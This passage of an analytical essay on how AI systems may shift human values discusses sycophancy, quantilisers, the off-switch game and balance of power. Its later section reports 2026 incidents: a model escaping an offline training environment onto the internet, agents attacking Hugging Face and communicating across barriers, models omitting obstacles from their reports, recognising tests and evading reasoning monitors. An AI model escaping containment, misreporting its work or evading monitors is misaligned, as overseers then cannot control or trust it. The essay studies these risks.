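If an AI persuades someone to support a tax by telling her it will reduce poverty, her opinion has changed, but she may care about poverty as much as before. The experiments measured opinions about policies and decisions to donate, and the AI systems persuaded people by making factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI changed people's moral stance, but people can change their moral judgment on one question without changing their values.

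Researchers could test whether assistants change values by measuring people's priorities before and after months of use, and comparing the changes with those in similar people who didn't use an assistant. They would need to look at averages as well as rank-order stability, since a popular assistant might shift everyone's priorities in the same direction without changing how people rank relative to one another.

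The difference between opinions and values may not matter for a system that maximises ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning from feedback mix people's preferences, beliefs and moods. A medical assistant can get a better rating by curing a patient, by convincing her that her symptoms are harmless, or by making her care less about her health.

It matters a great deal to the patient, though. If she has a false belief about her symptoms, a test result can show her that she was wrong by her own standards, but the same result may not bother her if she has stopped caring about her health. Repeated changes of opinion may also add up to a change of values. Someone who hears every day that her neighbourhood is dangerous might come to rank security above freedom in general, and keep that ranking after she moves away.

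### Values in unfamiliar conditions

The systems discussed so far change people because doing so raises the systems' scores. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai worries that even supposedly aligned AI systems could corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

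The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison between a person and a very badly designed AI. On this view, people are safe only in the sense that they have passed certain tests in a very narrow range of situations.

The enjoyment of praise, for example, is a fairly good guide to behaviour when praise comes from people who know us well and sometimes withhold it, but a poor one when a machine offers unlimited praise at any hour. This could happen even if the machine has no hidden aim and gives its users exactly what they ask for. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a mild case of how this can begin, since users' thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the flattery.

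Dai's argument is an analogy, and the evidence for it is limited. The long-running surveys that found fairly stable values can't settle the question because their participants lived in ordinary conditions. The persuasion experiments are slightly reassuring, since even the best AI systems moved people only moderately and most of the effect wore off. But the researchers told those systems to persuade people with information, rather than training them on millions of conversations to find whatever words work best on each person. Such training would be closer to how people search for inputs that fool a neural network.

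Thinking carefully about their values may not protect people, because careful thought can also lead to terrible conclusions, as when people decide from a grand theory of society that a whole class should be killed. The safeguard then is the gut feeling that killing them is wrong. But if unfamiliar conditions can distort both reflection and gut feelings, neither is a reliable check on the other.

### When a change of values is an improvement

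Some changes in values look like moral progress, which is a reason against forbidding AI systems from having any influence on people's values, even if a ban may seem safest. After the government programme in Andhra Pradesh, the women protected their food from flies, washed more often and demanded clean water and electricity from the local government. They had also become less satisfied, so a system that maximised their satisfaction would have counted the programme as a failure.

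Nussbaum also writes about Vasanti, who stayed in an abusive marriage for years because she thought women had to put up with abuse. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. A system that protected her original values would have worked against this change. Carroll and colleagues consider judging a system by the values people would have developed without it, but that standard would also have failed the women in Andhra Pradesh, who might never have protested without outside help.

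Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary arguments for drastically revising human values. These arguments give another reason not to fix today's values in place, because if they are even partly right, a system that prevented people from changing their values would preserve their mistakes.

Later approval can't be enough to make a change legitimate. The women in Andhra Pradesh told Nussbaum they were happy with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back, but influenced Bob wouldn't choose to go back either.

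A better test might be whether people would still accept the change if they knew how and why it happened. The women could hear a full account of the programme, including its purpose, and would probably still be glad of it. Bob might not accept his change if he learned that a system had shown him falsehoods because believers give higher ratings. But the test depends on people getting a true account, and Hackenburg's participants were poor at recognising false claims. A thorough enough influence could also change which explanations a person finds acceptable.

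Values can also change for the better without people learning new facts. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad, India, who made films for other poor women. Datania said that seeing women like themselves do something new gave her audience the confidence to try it too. An advertiser who shows happy people with a new phone uses much the same method. To approve of the films and distrust the advertisement, we have to judge what each encourages people to want, as well as how.

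Developers can't avoid such judgments by staying neutral. Carroll and colleagues expect most AI systems that interact with people to affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it.

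## What can keep an error in learned values from becoming permanent?

An error in learned values becomes permanent only if nobody corrects it, which may happen because people don't notice it, have come to like what the system does, or notice the error but can't stop the system. The error can lead to catastrophe only if the system is able to act on it on a large scale before anyone steps in. OpenAI stepped in within days when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

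Developers can try to limit how hard a system searches for high scores, give it a reason to accept correction, or find and fix its errors as they appear. Societies can try to keep any one system from controlling too much.

### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her paper, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser would start from ordinary strategies, such as those human traders use, rank them by expected profit, and choose at random from the top fraction q.

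Suppose a trader would ordinarily choose strategy x with probability P(x). According to the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the quantiliser chooses it with probability P(x)/q if it ranks above the cut-off and never if it ranks below. Strategies exactly at the cut-off share whatever probability is left. No strategy therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which limits the harm:

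expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ c/q

Here c counts only the expected harm from ordinary behaviour, so profits can't offset a crash. If ordinary trading has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

The bound holds even if every disastrous strategy is at the top of the ranking, and nobody needs to know which strategies those are. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely to be fine, but someone who searches the heap for the apple that scores highest on a faulty measure may end up with a bad one.

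Quantilisers work well when some ordinary options are good. In the earlier example, where one option in a million is a top-rated disaster, a maximiser that considers every option scores 0, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 scores about 99.5 out of 100 on average. But like the chi-squared penalty, quantilisation limits the chance of rare successes. With the same q, a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure rises to at most one in ten million.

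*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this kind of restraint won't be worth the lost performance, because it restricts a system's planning everywhere, even where there is no danger. Developers can improve performance by lowering q, but the guarantee weakens in proportion. In the trading example, the guarantee is useless once q reaches one in a million.

The guarantee also covers only one choice. A quantiliser that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. Developers also need a set of ordinary options they can trust. They could record what traders do, but no such record exists for tasks people have never done, such as settling other stars. Even ordinary behaviour can become dangerous when a machine repeats it. A trade that is harmless for one fund might crash the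 market if a million copies of a system made it at once.

Developers can instead limit how far ahead a system plans. In myopic training, they reward or penalise it only for what happens within a short period, so training doesn't encourage plans that pay off later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with feedback on whether each step deserved approval, kept language-model agents from cheating in ways that took several steps. Myopic training needn't make a system worse at short tasks, but it doesn't prevent tricks that work immediately, such as flattery, and any long-term judgment has to come from whoever approves the steps.

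### Giving a system a reason to accept correction

A maximiser normally has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can change this. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

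Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and always decides correctly, the robot does best by waiting for her decision, which is worth 7 on average because she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad.

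Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This is because the robot learns something about the action from her decision. It would learn nothing from being turned off by lightning, so it would have no reason to leave the switch exposed to lightning.

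People aren't perfectly rational, and the researchers point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer her a big red off switch. In the example above, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the action looks more likely to be good than bad, the robot should wait only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If it is 95% sure the action is good, it will ignore anyone it expects to be wrong more than one time in twenty.

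A robot that overestimates how often people are wrong may ignore people it should listen to. If people are wrong 10% of the time but the robot's estimate is 40%, it acts at once and gets an average payoff of 4, though waiting would have given it 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error as random mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise, and leave the effects of a mistaken model to future work.

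In practice, overseers' errors can be systematic, and the system they oversee can cause them. In the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people misjudged more than half of one trained model's answers. A robot that expected its overseers to be wrong that often would have no reason to wait for their decision, even if they were wrong because its training had taught it to mislead them.

A robot that is too confident in its learned values also loses its reason to defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot which is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never makes mistakes. More ratings can make a robot this confident even when most of the raters are wrong. Developers can't solve this by making the robot unsure of everything, because it then wouldn't know which actions to propose. The more actions the robot has to choose from, the more usefulness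 it loses.

The game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the action's value as a random draw that the human can see and the robot can't. This assumption is reasonable if the robot is offering her coffee, but less reasonable if it is proposing to redesign an economy.

Above all, the robot's objective must be what is best for the human. A system that pursues high ratings for their own sake, as Wentworth feared, could be very unsure how to get them and still have no reason to accept being switched off for her benefit.

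### Learning from mistakes when one could be the last

Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right the first time. They build one, see how it fails, and improve the next. Yudkowsky accepts that this would work for AI if people could repeat it without limit. In his essay for MIRI, he thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed all the galaxies, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

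His premise is that people can't undo some mistakes. At some level of ability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, for example by hacking enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He calls the first attempt to run a system at that level the first critical try. Developers can make many mistakes before then and learn from them, but a serious enough mistake on that try would leave nobody alive to correct it.

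Yudkowsky also doubts that lessons from weaker systems will carry over. A more intelligent system has more options, so new problems may appear and old ones may return after developers think they have fixed them. One such problem is a system that deliberately behaves well to deceive its testers. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this one does.

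Researchers could try to produce the problems they expect from stronger systems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps, but only if they predict the right problems, produce them in a realistic form and find solutions that still work on the stronger systems. He also thinks they have little time, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can.

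Whether people can correct an error depends largely on whether systems become dangerous suddenly. If abilities grow gradually, a system slightly too weak to take control might try and fail, which would warn everyone. Yudkowsky expects a system with bad goals to hide them until it is almost certain to succeed. But a system might misjudge its chances or not plan that carefully, so early failures are possible. Trial and error then works if those failures are similar enough to later ones and people respond to them.

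### Errors that OpenAI found in 2026

In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for 20 September. If the date is correct, OpenAI took 18 days to stop training.

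Before resuming, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company had closed many routes to the internet but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every such service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models without any internet access. It also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

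The response was quick, but it showed how much OpenAI had missed in July. METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities in October, after training had restarted. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The company has been reviewing its models' activity since the July attack, so it may have discovered many of these incidents only after the attack.

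OpenAI found another problem before it reached the public, and in late September decided not to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model hadn't met safety standards. OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

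OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and reported its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version before the cancelled one, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

This is similar to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 is being compared with GPT-6 Astra, so it may still be more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Either way, finding a fault before release didn't ensure that the next model was free of it.

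OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models improve. He thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch a particular attempt at sabotage or escape, but only for now.

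A system would need to recognise tests to deceive its testers reliably, but it could recognise a test without deceiving anyone. Defenders of trial and error can point out that researchers are seeing the ability to recognise tests in models that people can still switch off. But if it develops into the deception Yudkowsky describes, about half of the problems have yet to appear, by his rough guess.

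These faults were also fairly easy to recognise, which helped. Going online without permission breaks a rule, and a monitor can check for that. A slightly wrong idea of what makes a life go well could be harder to detect, because a model that has learned it might break no rules and its users might rate it highly.

### Keeping any one system from controlling everything

Carlsmith thinks much of the apparent danger comes from assuming that a single agent takes control of everything and then optimises as hard as it can. People have always had different values, and they get along partly because laws, checks and balances, and limits on each person's power stop anyone from becoming a dictator. He therefore suggests that AI alignment may be more about the balance of power than about values.

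Suppose ten AI systems each control a tenth of the world's resources, and one of them has ruinous values. If the others can defend their shares, about a tenth is lost. But if developers trained all ten on similar ratings, the systems may share the same error, and dividing power between them would do little to limit the loss. The systems might also work together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The agents that OpenAI tested afterwards also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them.

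Even a world of AI systems with truly different values might have no place for people. Carlsmith imagines one system that wants as many staples as possible and another that wants thumbtacks. The two might fight or trade with each other, but all the humans could still be dead. Yudkowsky expects people to be so much weaker than such systems that they would have nothing to trade and couldn't defend themselves. Carlsmith concludes that goodness needs enough power behind it to be protected, but not power over everything. Dividing power therefore protects people only while they, or systems that care about them, hold a real share of it.

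Competition can also change which values have power, even if every system starts with the values its developers intended. Suppose one system reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10% a year, while a second spends some of its income on people's welfare and grows by 8%. If they start with equal resources, the second system controls about 14% of their combined resources after a hundred years and 0.4% after three hundred.

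Systems with good values don't always lose to their competitors. An honest system might grow faster because others are more willing to trade with it. Laws could also require every system to spend the same share on welfare, so that generosity is no longer a disadvantage. But someone has to be strong enough to enforce those laws, and if the enforcer is a single government or AI system, its errors become harder to correct.

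AI companies already face a version of this pressure. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. A company that stops training for 11 days to repair its safeguards gives its rivals 11 days to catch up, unless they stop too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development.
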